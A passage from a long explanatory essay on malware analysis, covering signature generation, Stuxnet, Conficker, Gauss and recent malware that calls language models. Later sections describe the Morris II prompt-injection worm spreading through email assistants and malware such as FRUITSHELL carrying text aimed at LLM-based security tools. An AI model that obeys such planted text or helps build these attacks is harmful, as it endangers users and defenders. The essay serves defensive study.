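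For the tests, the researchers made re-encoding versions of real attacks by filling every byte that could vary with random values. This made the test harder than one using the tools then available. When they ran one such tool, Clet, 100 times on the same code, some fragments appeared in all 100 results. They then counted false alarms in ten days of web traffic and in a million requests to a domain name server. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

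| Signature | Web attack: false alarms in 125,301 messages | Domain name attack: false alarms in 1,000,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single string | About 115,900 | 3,279 |
| Best single string | 10 | 23 |
| All strings, any order | 3 | 0 |
| All strings, in order | 1 | 0 |
| Scored strings | 10 | 23 |

None of these signatures missed a copy of the attack, and Polygraph needed only three copies to produce them. With two, it treated coincidental similarities between the copies as invariants, and the resulting signatures missed all other copies.

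The researchers made Polygraph's task easier by assuming that some other system had already separated suspicious traffic from normal traffic, although they allowed for mistakes in that separation. They mixed five copies of an attack with increasing numbers of harmless messages. The signatures that required every string still caught the attack, but the scored signatures failed completely once more than 80 percent of the collection was harmless.

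An attacker who knows how Polygraph works can also mislead it. The worm could at first carry fixed strings it doesn't need, so that they end up in the signature, and later drop them. A signature that requires every string would then stop working. A scored signature should cope better, because a message can still reach the threshold without the dropped strings, but scored signatures also produced more false alarms.

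### Describing the flaw

Polygraph compares attacks to find the parts that stay the same. Analysts can get a more dependable description of an attack by examining the program it targets, because the program's flaw keeps those parts the same.

For Slammer, Singh and colleagues suggest a rule that matches any packet longer than 100 bytes sent to port 1434. The rule catches the worm, which is 376 bytes long, and probably any other attack that overflows the same space. It lets short, legitimate requests through, whereas the filters that operators installed during the outbreak dropped everything sent to that port. Anyone could have written the 100-byte rule in the summer of 2002, when Litchfield found the flaw, six months before the worm appeared.

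In *Shield* (2004), Wang, Guo and colleagues proposed distributing such rules as a first line of defence. They observed that people put off installing patches, even ones long available, because they think patches are unreliable and disruptive. A shield is a filter on the vulnerable computer that checks its network traffic for anything that would trigger a known flaw. It doesn't change the faulty program, so an administrator can easily remove it if it causes trouble. Running the filter on the computer also avoids a problem that Singh and colleagues regard as fundamental for EarlyBird, which can't read encrypted traffic passing through the network.

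A shield would still have to reach the machines whose owners ignored the patch, and it helps only with flaws that somebody has found and understood. People wrote these rules by hand, which takes skill and time.

In 2006 Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, tried to produce them automatically from a single captured attack. They began with an exact definition. Let *P* be the program and *c* a condition that means something has gone wrong, such as writing past the end of the memory set aside for a request. The inputs that exploit the flaw are then

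L = { x : running P on x meets condition c }

A perfect signature would match every input in *L* and nothing else. A signature that misses some of *L* lets attacks through, and one that matches inputs outside *L* causes false alarms. Whether *x* is in *L* depends only on whether it triggers the flaw, not on how it was produced or whether it came from a worm, a student or a language model.

One example is a small program that accepts requests starting with the letter g, skips any spaces, and copies the web address that follows into a four-character buffer. The signature matches a g in upper or lower case, followed by any number of spaces and then at least five characters that aren't spaces. Changing the characters in the address doesn't help an attacker avoid the signature, because an address of four characters or fewer doesn't overflow the buffer.

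For real programs it is much harder to be exact. The most accurate signature is a cut-down copy of the vulnerable program that runs on each input and checks whether that input would trigger the flaw, but it may never finish. A set of logical formulas always finishes but can only approximate the program's loops. A pattern like the one in the example is the fastest, but it can't check, say, whether a number in the message matches the message's length. Brumley and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, a mathematical result which implies that neither of the faster forms can avoid both false alarms and misses in every case, and they chose to accept misses.

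The researchers tested the method on a web server called ATPhttpd and on BIND, which is widely used domain name software. Their system worked from the compiled programs and one attack on each. It produced the ATPhttpd signature in just over a second, and the BIND signature caused no false alarms in a million requests. The researchers call the ATPhttpd signature "almost perfect" and write that their signatures will catch all variants.

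The paper's details don't support that. Attackers can exploit the flaw with either a "get" or a "head" request, but the signature matches only "get". It also requires slashes at particular positions deep inside the file name, because the one captured attack had them there. The flaw doesn't require those slashes, so an attacker could get past the signature by leaving them out. The researchers had analysed only the route that the captured attack took through the program. Their prototype could cover every route in their small example, but not in the two real programs, which relied on very large library functions.

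Caballero, Liang and colleagues, including Dawn Song from the 2006 paper, later made the same criticism of signature generators in general. They wrote that existing methods produced signatures with limited coverage, which attackers could often evade by slightly varying the attack. Their own tool explored many routes to the flaw and, in their experiments, produced compact signatures that covered much more of it.

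Pattern extraction still has some practical advantages. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) note in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that computers can generate and match pattern-based signatures efficiently. EarlyBird also worked without information about which program a worm was attacking, while Brumley and colleagues' system needed a copy of the program, a captured attack and a definition of what counts as going wrong. In an outbreak, defenders could sensibly use the quicker pattern-based signature first and replace it once they understood the flaw.

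### What an attacker can't change

A defence lasts as long as the attacker can't change what it relies on. Registering WannaCry's first domain did not stop the altered copies that followed. A rule against rapid scanning lasts longer, because the attacker can evade it only by spreading more slowly or finding targets some other way. A correct filter for the SMB flaw would have stopped every copy that exploited the flaw, including those not yet written.

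The first kind of defence is almost useless against an attacker that writes new code each time, whether that is a person or malware that has a language model write its code. A byte signature made from one victim's copy may match nothing at the next victim, and Polygraph would have nothing to compare unless at least three attacks used the same flaw. New code doesn't help the attacker get past a filter for the flaw, because the request must still trigger the flaw.

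The filter fails if the attacker can also choose a new way in. The Morris worm had three, so a machine with a repaired sendmail could still be infected through finger. An attacker with a list of 50 known flaws needs only one that the victim hasn't fixed, and a defender who fixes the flaw used last time has closed only one of the 50. Some ways in don't involve a flaw in a program. The Morris worm also logged in with guessed passwords, and a login with the right password looks the same whether it comes from the account's owner or from a worm. A description of a vulnerability can't distinguish the two, so the defender has to go back to watching what the visitor does after logging in.

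## Which fixed programs resisted analysis?

Every copy of Slammer ran the same 376 bytes, and analysts explained them within hours. Stuxnet, Conficker and Gauss, which analysts studied between 2008 and 2013, are evidence that having a copy of a fixed program and some patience is not always enough to find out what the program is for. Skilled people had copies of all three, but part of each explanation lay outside the program.

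### What is behind the address?

Stuxnet was a worm that spread between Windows computers until it reached one used to program industrial controllers, the small computers that operate pumps, valves and motors. It then changed the controllers' code. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, revised four times, includes a timeline of the early investigation. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control systems, gives more dates in *Several reporters asked for our Stuxnet timeline, so here it is* (2010). *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, later described an older version of the worm.

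| Date | Since the first report | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2010 | 0 | VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian security company, reports the worm | Symantec |
| 6 August | 50 days | Symantec reports that it can alter controllers and hide the changes | Symantec |
| 16 September | 91 days | Langner names Iran's nuclear programme as the apparent target | Langner |
| 12 November | 148 days | Symantec explains the first attack routine | Symantec |
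| 11 February 2011 | 239 days | Symantec describes a second routine but not its purpose | Symantec |
| 2013 | Over 2½ years | Symantec explains the second routine | McDonald and colleagues |

By the end of September, Symantec's analysts had extracted all of the worm's controller code. They admitted in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), the post announcing their paper, that they still didn't know the target. They could see that the code set a certain address to a certain number, but not whether the address belonged to a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt, because that depended on how the particular plant was wired.

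Analysts could work out the timing from the code alone. The worm counted readings from the equipment, at most 60 a minute. The count started at 1,187,136, and the worm attacked once it reached 2,299,104. At 60 a minute, the 1,111,968 readings in between take almost 13 days. After an attack the count restarted from zero, so the next wait was nearly 27 days. But analysts couldn't tell from this arithmetic what the equipment was.

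The post also asked for help from people who had programmed controllers in several industries. The useful tips came from a Dutch expert on Profibus, a type of network that connects controllers to machinery. Each type of device on such a network has an identification number, and Stuxnet attacked only if it counted at least 33 entries with either of two numbers. The two numbers identified frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, from one company in Finland and another in Tehran.

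According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Breakthrough*, the worm also required the converters to run at between 807 and 1,210 Hz, which few industries need. The United States restricted exports of efficient converters that go above 600 Hz because uranium enrichment plants can use them. Over several months, Stuxnet briefly set the converters to 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,064 Hz. In *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that follows nuclear programmes, found the case that Stuxnet targeted centrifuges legitimate but wanted more confirmation.

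Langner had correctly pointed to Iran almost two months earlier, but he thought the Bushehr power plant was the most likely target. On 22 September, Schneier (2010) wrote in *The Stuxnet Worm* that there was little evidence for Bushehr. Four days later, Langner added the enrichment plant at Natanz as a possibility. Bushehr turned out not to be the target, so Schneier's caution was reasonable.

On 12 November Symantec wrote that it now understood the purpose of all of Stuxnet's code. This was premature, because the worm had a second attack routine for a more powerful Siemens controller. On 13 November Langner suggested that this second routine targeted a steam turbine at Bushehr.

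The second routine was incomplete. It relied on a block of data holding the commands for each device, but the function that should have created this block was missing. By February 2011 Symantec could see that the routine handled six groups of 164 devices, each divided into 15 clusters, and that it attacked 110 devices in each group but none in the tenth cluster. The analysts suspected that the devices were centrifuges but couldn't tell what the routine did to them.

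Someone who knew Natanz might have recognised it from those numbers. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) explains that until 2012 Iran arranged its centrifuges in groups of 164, with 15 stages, and fed in the uranium gas at the tenth stage.

McDonald and colleagues found the missing function in the older version of the worm. The function read the labels that engineers had given the plant's equipment and used them to identify each valve. It then closed most of the centrifuge valves, which would have raised the gas pressure and caused serious damage. It also recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them during the attack, so the plant's operators would have had little to report. Somebody had submitted this version to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, two and a half years before anyone reported Stuxnet. Langner says no antivirus company understood it at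 the time.

Even with both routines explained, nobody can tell from the code how much damage the worm did. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, links the worm to Iran's removal of about 1,000 centrifuges. President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges. But Langner points out that there is no information on how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could have had a different cause.

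### Orders that the worm didn't contain

Conficker began spreading in late 2008 through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had announced a patch on 23 October (Aben, 2009, *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*). It infected millions of machines. On 4 February 2009, three analysts at the research institute SRI International published *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, which analyses the worm's first two versions (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009).

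Each infected machine calculated a new list of domain names every day and looked for a server at each one, where the worm's creators could count the infected machines or leave new code. The first version started doing this on 26 November and the second on 1 January. An analyst who only ran a copy before those dates would have missed the behaviour.

Symantec explains that the authors did this because defenders can easily block one fixed domain, but blocking a long list that changes daily is impractical. However, anyone who decodes the calculation can work out the names in advance, register some of them first and receive the connections from infected machines, much as Hutchins later did with WannaCry's single domain. Symantec thought that outsiders could take over the whole network of infected machines this way, and that the authors knew it.

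SRI gave away tools based on its analysis. One searched a network for infected machines, and another let Snort, a program that checks traffic against signatures, detect the worm's traffic. *Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009) relied on SRI's description of the worm and focused on containing it.

The worm's creators also kept revising it. In a third version, infected machines could find one another by scanning and exchange new code directly. SRI captured this part on 5 March 2009. The full account, *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009), is dated 21 September, 200 days later. The analysts had to work through deliberately obfuscated code. Defenders probably had something useful sooner, because SRI's main report, last updated on 19 March, already advertised a study of this part and a tool for detecting it.

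In *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, the SRI analysts wrote that the "true main purpose" of the infected machines was not yet fully understood. Like the toy worm with two extra bytes, Conficker fetched its instructions from elsewhere. SRI could tell defenders where the instructions would arrive and how the worm would run them, but not what they would be, because that was up to the worm's creators, who may not have decided.

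### A lock without its key

Gauss was spyware that Kaspersky disclosed in 2012. Part of it travelled on infected USB sticks and contained an encrypted payload that Kaspersky's analysts could copy but not read. They asked for help in *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, published on Securelist, the company's research site.

Encryption alone rarely stops an analyst, because a program that decrypts itself on any victim's machine normally has to carry the key, as the Morris worm carried the number 129. Gauss instead made its key from the names of folders on the computer it had reached, and only the intended target had the right names.

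Such a lock works much like a password file. The program contains a fingerprint of the right names, produced by a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. On each computer, it does the same calculation with the names it finds and quits if the result doesn't match. If it matches, the program calculates the key from the names. An analyst can read all these steps without learning the names.

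Gauss's encryption is much harder to get past than a simple check. Hutchins could make WannaCry's check come out either way on his test machine. An analyst could skip Gauss's comparison of names, but the payload would still be encrypted.

The only practical approach is to guess, as the Morris worm guessed passwords. Kaspersky knew only that the folder's name had to start with a character from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew, or with a special symbol such as "~". It tried millions of combinations without success.

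If the folder's name had eight letters from the 28-letter Arabic alphabet, there would be 28⁸, or about 378 billion, possibilities. Each guess requires repeating Gauss's calculation 10,000 times, so a computer that could do a billion calculations a second would make 100,000 guesses a second and need about 44 days to try them all. With twelve letters, it would need more than 70,000 years. Gauss also combined the folder's name with a second entry from the computer's settings, which multiplies the work by the number of candidates for that entry.

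Securelist's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) reports that Jens Steube, who wrote the password-recovery program hashcat, released a free tool at the end of 2012 for making these guesses faster. Nobody appears to have published a report of decrypting the payload since then.

Kaspersky's Schouwenberg went further in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*, saying that even if somebody cracked the key, the world might never learn which configuration the attackers were looking for. This would be true if the key were found directly, but somebody who found it by guessing names would also learn the folder's name, though perhaps not whose computer had that folder.

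*On Gauss* (2012), a post on a cryptography blog, presents the lock as a response to the public dissection of Stuxnet. This guess about motive is plausible, since analysts eventually identified Natanz as the target from details in Stuxnet's code.

Defenders could still act against Gauss without knowing what its payload did. The USB sticks exploited the same flaw in Windows shortcuts as Stuxnet. Microsoft had patched that flaw in August 2010, so patched computers were protected against that route of infection. An owner could also run the comparison on its own to find out whether a particular computer was the target.

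Kaspersky later found similar encryption in the tools of a group of attackers it called Equation. Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers* reports that the key came from an identifier unique to the victim's Windows folder. Analysts have no realistic chance of guessing that identifier, but they can recover the key if the victim has kept the disk. To study malware like this, they need the infected machine as well as the malicious file.

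### A neural network as the lock

Kaspersky knew that it was looking for names. IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, presented proof-of-concept malware that would have kept analysts from knowing even what kind of thing to look for. A neural network recognised the intended victim, and its output supplied the key to the encrypted attack. For the demonstration, IBM hid WannaCry in a video-conferencing application.

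In an ordinary program, an analyst can read the condition, like the 13 in the toy worm. If the network had learned to recognise one person's face, the analyst would find only weights, none of which is the person's name or picture. Without a method for reading the network itself, the analyst would have to work out that it responds to faces, rather than to a voice or a location, and then show it photographs in the hope that one met the condition.

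SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe "DeepLocker" as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology* argues that Stuxnet, hidden this way, would almost certainly never have escaped or been reverse engineered. But locking the payload wouldn't have affected the spreading routines, which had carried Stuxnet to about 100,000 computers by the end of September 2010, according to Symantec. Analysts would still have caught the worm, read those routines and identified the Windows flaws they used. The argument is stronger for the payload, because nobody could have extracted the controller code and sent it to a Profibus expert.

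### Can a program recognise every virus?

One limit also remains, however much outside knowledge an analyst has. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) showed that defending against viruses, defined here as programs that copy themselves into other programs, is infeasible in large classes of systems. *Cure of Computer Viruses* gives a short proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus.

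Suppose that such a detector exists and call it D. It accepts any program, always finishes and is always right. Since D is itself a program, somebody can put it inside a new one, called CV, which does this:

- If D says that CV is a virus, do nothing.
- If D says that CV is not a virus, infect another program.

If D classifies CV as a virus, CV never infects anything, so it isn't one. If D classifies CV as not a virus, CV infects another program, so it is one. D is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so D can't exist.

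The proof rules out a single method that works on every program, but it doesn't show that CV is hard to understand. D can't answer correctly about CV, because CV does the opposite of whatever D answers. An analyst can run D, see its answer and predict what CV will do, because CV's behaviour doesn't depend on the analyst's prediction.

Designers of detectors can also accept some errors, as Brumley and colleagues did with their signatures, or have the detector report an inconclusive result. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends methods that work well in practice.

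An analyst with one specimen needs an answer only for that specimen, and for Slammer, reading one short loop was enough. Kaspersky was stuck because it lacked a few names, a problem unrelated to Cohen's argument.

A program can be easy to read even though nobody can predict what it will do. For example, it could test the even numbers from 4 upwards and start infecting other machines as soon as it found one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have searched for such a number for centuries without finding one or proving that none exists. A worm's author would have little use for this design, because they couldn't predict whether the worm would ever spread either.

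## What do analysts find in malware that calls a language model?

Gauss carried its payload inside it, though nobody could decrypt it. Since 2025, analysts have captured malware that leaves out part of its code. The program sends a prompt (a written instruction) to a language model and executes the reply. The harmful commands may exist only while the program runs, and they may differ between victims.

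### LameHug in Ukraine

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, received reports that government bodies were getting suspicious emails that appeared to come from ministry officials. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (CERT-UA, 2025) describes the attachment, an archive containing a Python program that the team named LameHug. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the team's advisory, which linked the program with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group.

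Some copies posed as image generators. In a sample that the software company Splunk examined, the script accepts requests for pictures and starts a background task that does the stealing.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, reprints two of its prompts. The program sent them through Hugging Face's online service to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model for writing code. One prompt was for a line of Windows commands to collect details of the computer and its network, and the other was for a command to copy documents out of three of the user's folders. The program ran the replies without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. This was the first time Google's analysts had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

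A disassembler could recover the toy worm's instructions but not what each was for. LameHug contains a plain-English description of its purpose, written for the model, but not the instructions for carrying it out. An analyst can therefore quickly see what the program was meant to do, but can't list the commands that ran on a particular victim's machine.

The missing commands matter less in this case because both prompts specify the same folder for the results, so every run should collect its files there whichever commands the model chose. A defender could watch for that folder, much as Purdue's staff blocked the Morris worm by creating a directory with the right name. The attackers can pick another folder in the next version, and Google had already seen newer samples with added obfuscation.

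### Mostly trials

LameHug is unusual because somebody used it. The table covers the better-documented programs, based on reports from the sources above, the security company ESET (2025), and Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), which describes work by Cisco Talos.

| Program | What the model supplied | Where the model ran | Seen in attacks? |
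|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Windows commands | Hugging Face's service | Yes |
| QUIETVAULT | A search for passwords and keys | AI tools already installed by the victim | Yes |
| PromptLock | Scripts to find, steal and encrypt files | A local server | No, a university prototype |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the program itself | Google's Gemini | No, unfinished |
| HONESTCUE | Code to fetch and start other malware | Google's Gemini | Probably only a trial |
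| PromptSpy | Where to tap on a phone's screen | Google's Gemini | ESET had seen no victims |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | A choice from a fixed menu | Four commercial services | No |

PromptLock shows how little a specimen may reveal about who made it and why. ESET found it on VirusTotal and announced it on 27 August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, though probably a proof of concept. It had been made by researchers at New York University, and according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion arose because they had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET found this out two days after the announcement, but ESET dates its correction 3 September.

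Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) tries to measure how much of this malware is experimental. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples connected with AI in some way and found only 12 of them on its customers' computers. Many of the others were recognisable as experiments because they attacked only the machine they ran on or demanded that ransom be sent to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money.

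The 3 percent figure, however, is almost no evidence about malware that calls a model, because the records of customers' computers end in June 2025, before CERT-UA reported LameHug, and Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 samples as calling a model while running. Most were builds of FunkSec, ransomware apparently written with AI help. (The text counts seven builds, but the list of samples has eight, which is the number needed to reach 12.) Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malware is written but not how it executes, which is fair for those 12 but wrong for LameHug. Palo Alto Networks also sells the products that it says blocked all the malware.

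### When the program rewrites itself

PROMPTFLUX, which Google's analysts identified in early June 2025, comes closest to the re-encoding worm described in the first section. One version was designed to have Gemini rewrite its whole source code every hour. It also tried to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders, though someone would presumably have had to open the copy for it to run.

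Unlike that worm, PROMPTFLUX relies on Gemini to rewrite its code, so it doesn't contain the rules for its own disguises. One variant requested the latest version of the model, so the disguises would change whenever Google updated it. An analyst who repeated the experiment a year later would be testing a different model.

But the prompt told Gemini to keep three things in every new version: the decoy program that hid the malware, the access key for Gemini, and the instructions for rewriting. Each copy needed the key and the instructions to rewrite itself again, so both were invariants that analysts could search for. In some samples the author had switched off the self-modification function, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's machine.

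HONESTCUE leaves even less behind. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that the malware requests a short C# program from Gemini, compiles it and runs it in memory, so the generated code never reaches the disk. To recover that code from a particular victim, an analyst would need a copy of the machine's memory taken in time, as with the WannaCry keys, or a record from Google.

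The prompts are harmless on their own. They ask for a program that downloads a file and starts it, which ordinary installers do all day, so Google would have had little reason to refuse them. (Google's report of May 2026 says that HONESTCUE asks for help with disguising VBScript. That description fits PROMPTFLUX, and the February account, which reprints the prompts, is more reliable.)

### How far test runs can replace reading

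CLOSEDQUORUM gives its models much less freedom. It asks four of them (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) to vote on whether to steal data, inject code into another program or set itself up to survive a restart. Talos confirmed this from the program file alone. The copy had dummy access keys, so the analysts never saw it run from start to finish.

If the program made five such decisions, there would be 3⁵, or 243, possible sequences, and nobody could predict which one a victim would get. But an analyst would still have to read only three routines. Since the menu is part of the program, the analyst can rule out anything that isn't on it, which is the kind of guarantee people wanted in 1988.

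LameHug has no fixed list of commands, so an analyst who wants to know what else it might do has to test it. Suppose the analyst sends one of its prompts to the language model 300 times and no reply contains a command to delete a file. If 1 percent of replies contained one, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The analyst can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is below 1 percent.

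The rate of replies that delete files could still be one in a thousand. At that rate, 300 tests would miss the behavior 74 percent of the time, and 10,000 infected machines that each sent the prompt once would receive about ten such replies. With the Slammer worm, analysts could rule out this kind of surprise by reading its 376 bytes.

### Keys and prompts as evidence

A program that uses a commercial model normally has to identify itself with an access key and send the model a prompt. Most malware authors write both into the program. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, a 2025 conference talk by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, described how their team at SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, used these embedded keys and prompts to find such malware.

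Analysts first searched a year of files on VirusTotal for API keys. Each provider's keys have a recognisable format. OpenAI's contain the company's name encoded as eight characters, which is long enough to make chance matches very rare.

The search returned more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that most of the files were non-malicious programs whose developers had carelessly left a key inside. Finding a key therefore shows that a program may call a model, but doesn't show that the program is harmful.

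Prompts were more useful because they show what the program requests from the model. The team searched program files for text structured like a prompt and used a small language model to judge whether each request looked malicious. They found MalTerminal, a Windows program that prompts GPT-4 for either ransomware or a way to control the machine remotely. The Hacker News (2025) reports that MalTerminal probably dates from before November 2023 and that there is no evidence anybody used it in an attack. It may be the oldest known malware of this type, which would weaken ESET's claim that PromptLock came first.

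Talos's search tool, CAIRN, works in a similar way but only needs information about files, not the files themselves. It sorts them into three tiers. The first contains files with any text related to AI, the second those where a combination of clues suggests that the program really uses a model, and the third confirmed malware families. (Attackers use an unrelated tool that is also called CAIRN.)

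The tiers are needed because the clues can be misleading. While hunting for malware that used a language model, the network company Akamai found a program whose traffic looked like calls to a model but was actually communication with the program's operators. An administrator used to ignoring traffic to AI services might have let it through.

These searches depend on malware authors taking few precautions. An author could encrypt the prompt, as Morris masked his strings, but the program must still carry the key, which analysts can usually find. If the program instead fetches the prompt from a server when it runs, then analysts, as with Conficker's orders, cannot recover it unless somebody records it in transit.

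### Cutting off the model

Google disabled the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX. For malware that relies on a hosted model, disabling an account is similar to WannaCry's kill switch, since one company's action affects every copy that uses the account. It is also more dependable, because LameHug has no commands to run if it can't reach its model, whereas WannaCry encrypted the victim's files if it couldn't reach the kill-switch domain.

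Providers also see things that victims can't. An Iranian group called TEMP.Zagros pasted one of its scripts into Gemini and asked for help. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the group's operations. An outside analyst might have taken weeks to find them, or never found them.

This defence can come too late. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) mentions a network of hijacked machines that used stolen credentials to make millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours before anyone revoked them. LameHug's two published prompts would need only two calls per victim, so a stolen key that lasted for a million calls could be used against half a million victims. Revoking it afterwards would not recover their documents. Revocation works better against a program like PROMPTFLUX,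 which needed the model again every hour.

ESET (2026) discovered PromptSpy, an Android program aimed mainly at people in Argentina. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini replies with the taps needed to keep the program from being closed. This lets the same program work on phones with different layouts. ESET reported that the model and the prompt were fixed in the code, so nobody could change them.

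Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that PromptSpy's operators can send it a new Gemini key at any time, so revoking the old one stops it only briefly. The goal given to the model is also separate from the fixed prompt, so Google thinks the malware's author meant to use the same component for other tasks. An analyst with the program file can explain how PromptSpy uses Gemini, but can't identify every task its operators may later give it.

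CLOSEDQUORUM's voting rule may be another precaution. It breaks ties by following DeepSeek's choice first, then Qwen's, then Mistral's, then Gemini's. If all four models answer, their votes on three options can only tie two against two, so DeepSeek's choice is always among the tied ones. The rest of the order matters only when DeepSeek hasn't answered. The author may have expected some of the providers to be unavailable, but the rule could just as well be standard defensive programming.

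QUIETVAULT, which steals access tokens from software developers, uses AI tools that the victim has already installed. Analysts can find the prompt in the malware. But if the tool works through the victim's own account, the activity would look to the AI provider like a paying customer searching their own files.

### When the model runs on a captured machine

PromptLock ran gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on a local server. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* points out that this leaves no calls to a provider to track, and that the program behaves slightly differently each time. No company can revoke the attacker's access to the model either.

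Defenders have no kill switch for PromptLock, but they can still read its prompts, which are written into its code. ESET could tell from the sample that the generated scripts were meant to list files, inspect them, steal some and encrypt others, and that the malware's author had apparently not yet added a function to destroy data.

When malware uses a model with downloadable weights, analysts can run the same prompts on that model repeatedly, without asking a provider and without the model changing in the meantime. If they also know the random sampling settings, they may be able to reproduce a particular run. They can do neither with PROMPTFLUX.

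The model's size is another obstacle for the attacker. Twenty billion weights at half a byte each take up 10 billion bytes, about 27 million times as much as Slammer. The malware has to find a machine that already has the model, download the model, or connect to the attacker's server. A sudden 10-gigabyte download is easy to notice, and many office computers would run the model very slowly or not at all. Defenders can block a connection to the attacker's server, as with older malware. These limits will matter less as small models improve, and developers' machines often have suitable models already.

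Ransomware has to open and rewrite many files, whoever wrote its code, so a rule that detects this behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the script. PromptLock was never a real test of such rules because, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, it doesn't work outside the laboratory.

### Laboratory worms

None of these programs is a worm in the full sense. Researchers have built worms that depend on language models, but only in laboratories.

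In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a worm named Morris II. It targeted email assistants that use a language model to draft replies and look up earlier messages for context. The worm was a passage of text inside an email. When an assistant retrieved that email, the text made the model copy the passage into its next reply, which carried it to another user's mailbox. The researchers tried the worm in their own test system with Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA, and used it to send spam and extract personal data.

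Prompt injection means planting text that a model will treat as instructions. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that these attacks, which they call promptware, have developed from single tricks into seven-stage operations that resemble malware.

A worm like Morris II also has an invariant. Its wording can vary a great deal, but it spreads only if its text gets from the model's input into its output. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi designed a defence that compares the input with the output and raises an alarm when they are too similar. In their tests it caught every attempt by the worm to spread, with false alarms on 1.5 percent of harmless messages. A person whose assistant handles 100 emails a day would see one or two false alarms daily, many more than the San Diego researchers accepted from EarlyBird, but the check doesn't require anyone to have seen the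 worm before.

Comparing an assistant's input and output would not catch the University of Toronto's prototype worm, mentioned in the first section, because it doesn't need an assistant to repeat its text. Patches and vulnerability signatures would still work against it.

### Language models that read malware

Analysts have started using language models too. In August 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, a system that examines a program file with decompilers and other tools, decides whether it is malicious, and records its evidence for a person to check. Two measures of its performance are precision, the share of the files it calls malicious that are malicious, and recall, the share of all malicious files that it finds.

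On a public set of Windows drivers, the system reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. Microsoft then tried it on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated tools had failed to classify and were waiting for human experts. Precision was still 0.89, but recall fell to 0.26. The system wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the harmless files.

These three numbers are enough to estimate how many malicious files the system caught and missed. If 4,000 files contain *M* malicious ones, the system correctly flags 0.26*M* and wrongly flags 0.04(4,000 − *M*). Since 89 percent of the flagged files are malicious, *M* is about 2,200. The system therefore caught roughly 570 malicious files, missed more than 1,600, and raised about 70 false alarms.

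That could save experts a lot of work on the files it flags, but they would still have to examine the other 3,350 or so, almost half of them malicious. A verdict also provides much less information than the analysts of 1988 produced. It can be used to block a file, but the owner of an infected machine can't learn from it what the program stole.

In Help Net Security's interview *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat research at HUMAN Security, said that a person on her team reviews every conclusion before it is released. One reason for this caution is that malware authors have begun to include text aimed at language models. FRUITSHELL, which Google has seen in real attacks, contains prompts intended to get it past security systems that use these models. A disassembler treats such text as data, but a language model reads it through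 the same channel as the analyst's instructions and may follow it. Talos traced one trick of this kind to someone who teaches simulated attacks, and found it in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers.

Malware writers can also use models to make a specimen tedious to read. LONGSTREAM, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, contains a lot of code that does nothing useful, including 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time. In a similar program, CANFAIL, comments apparently written by the model identify blocks that are never used. Compiling a program removes its comments, so analysts can't count on having them.

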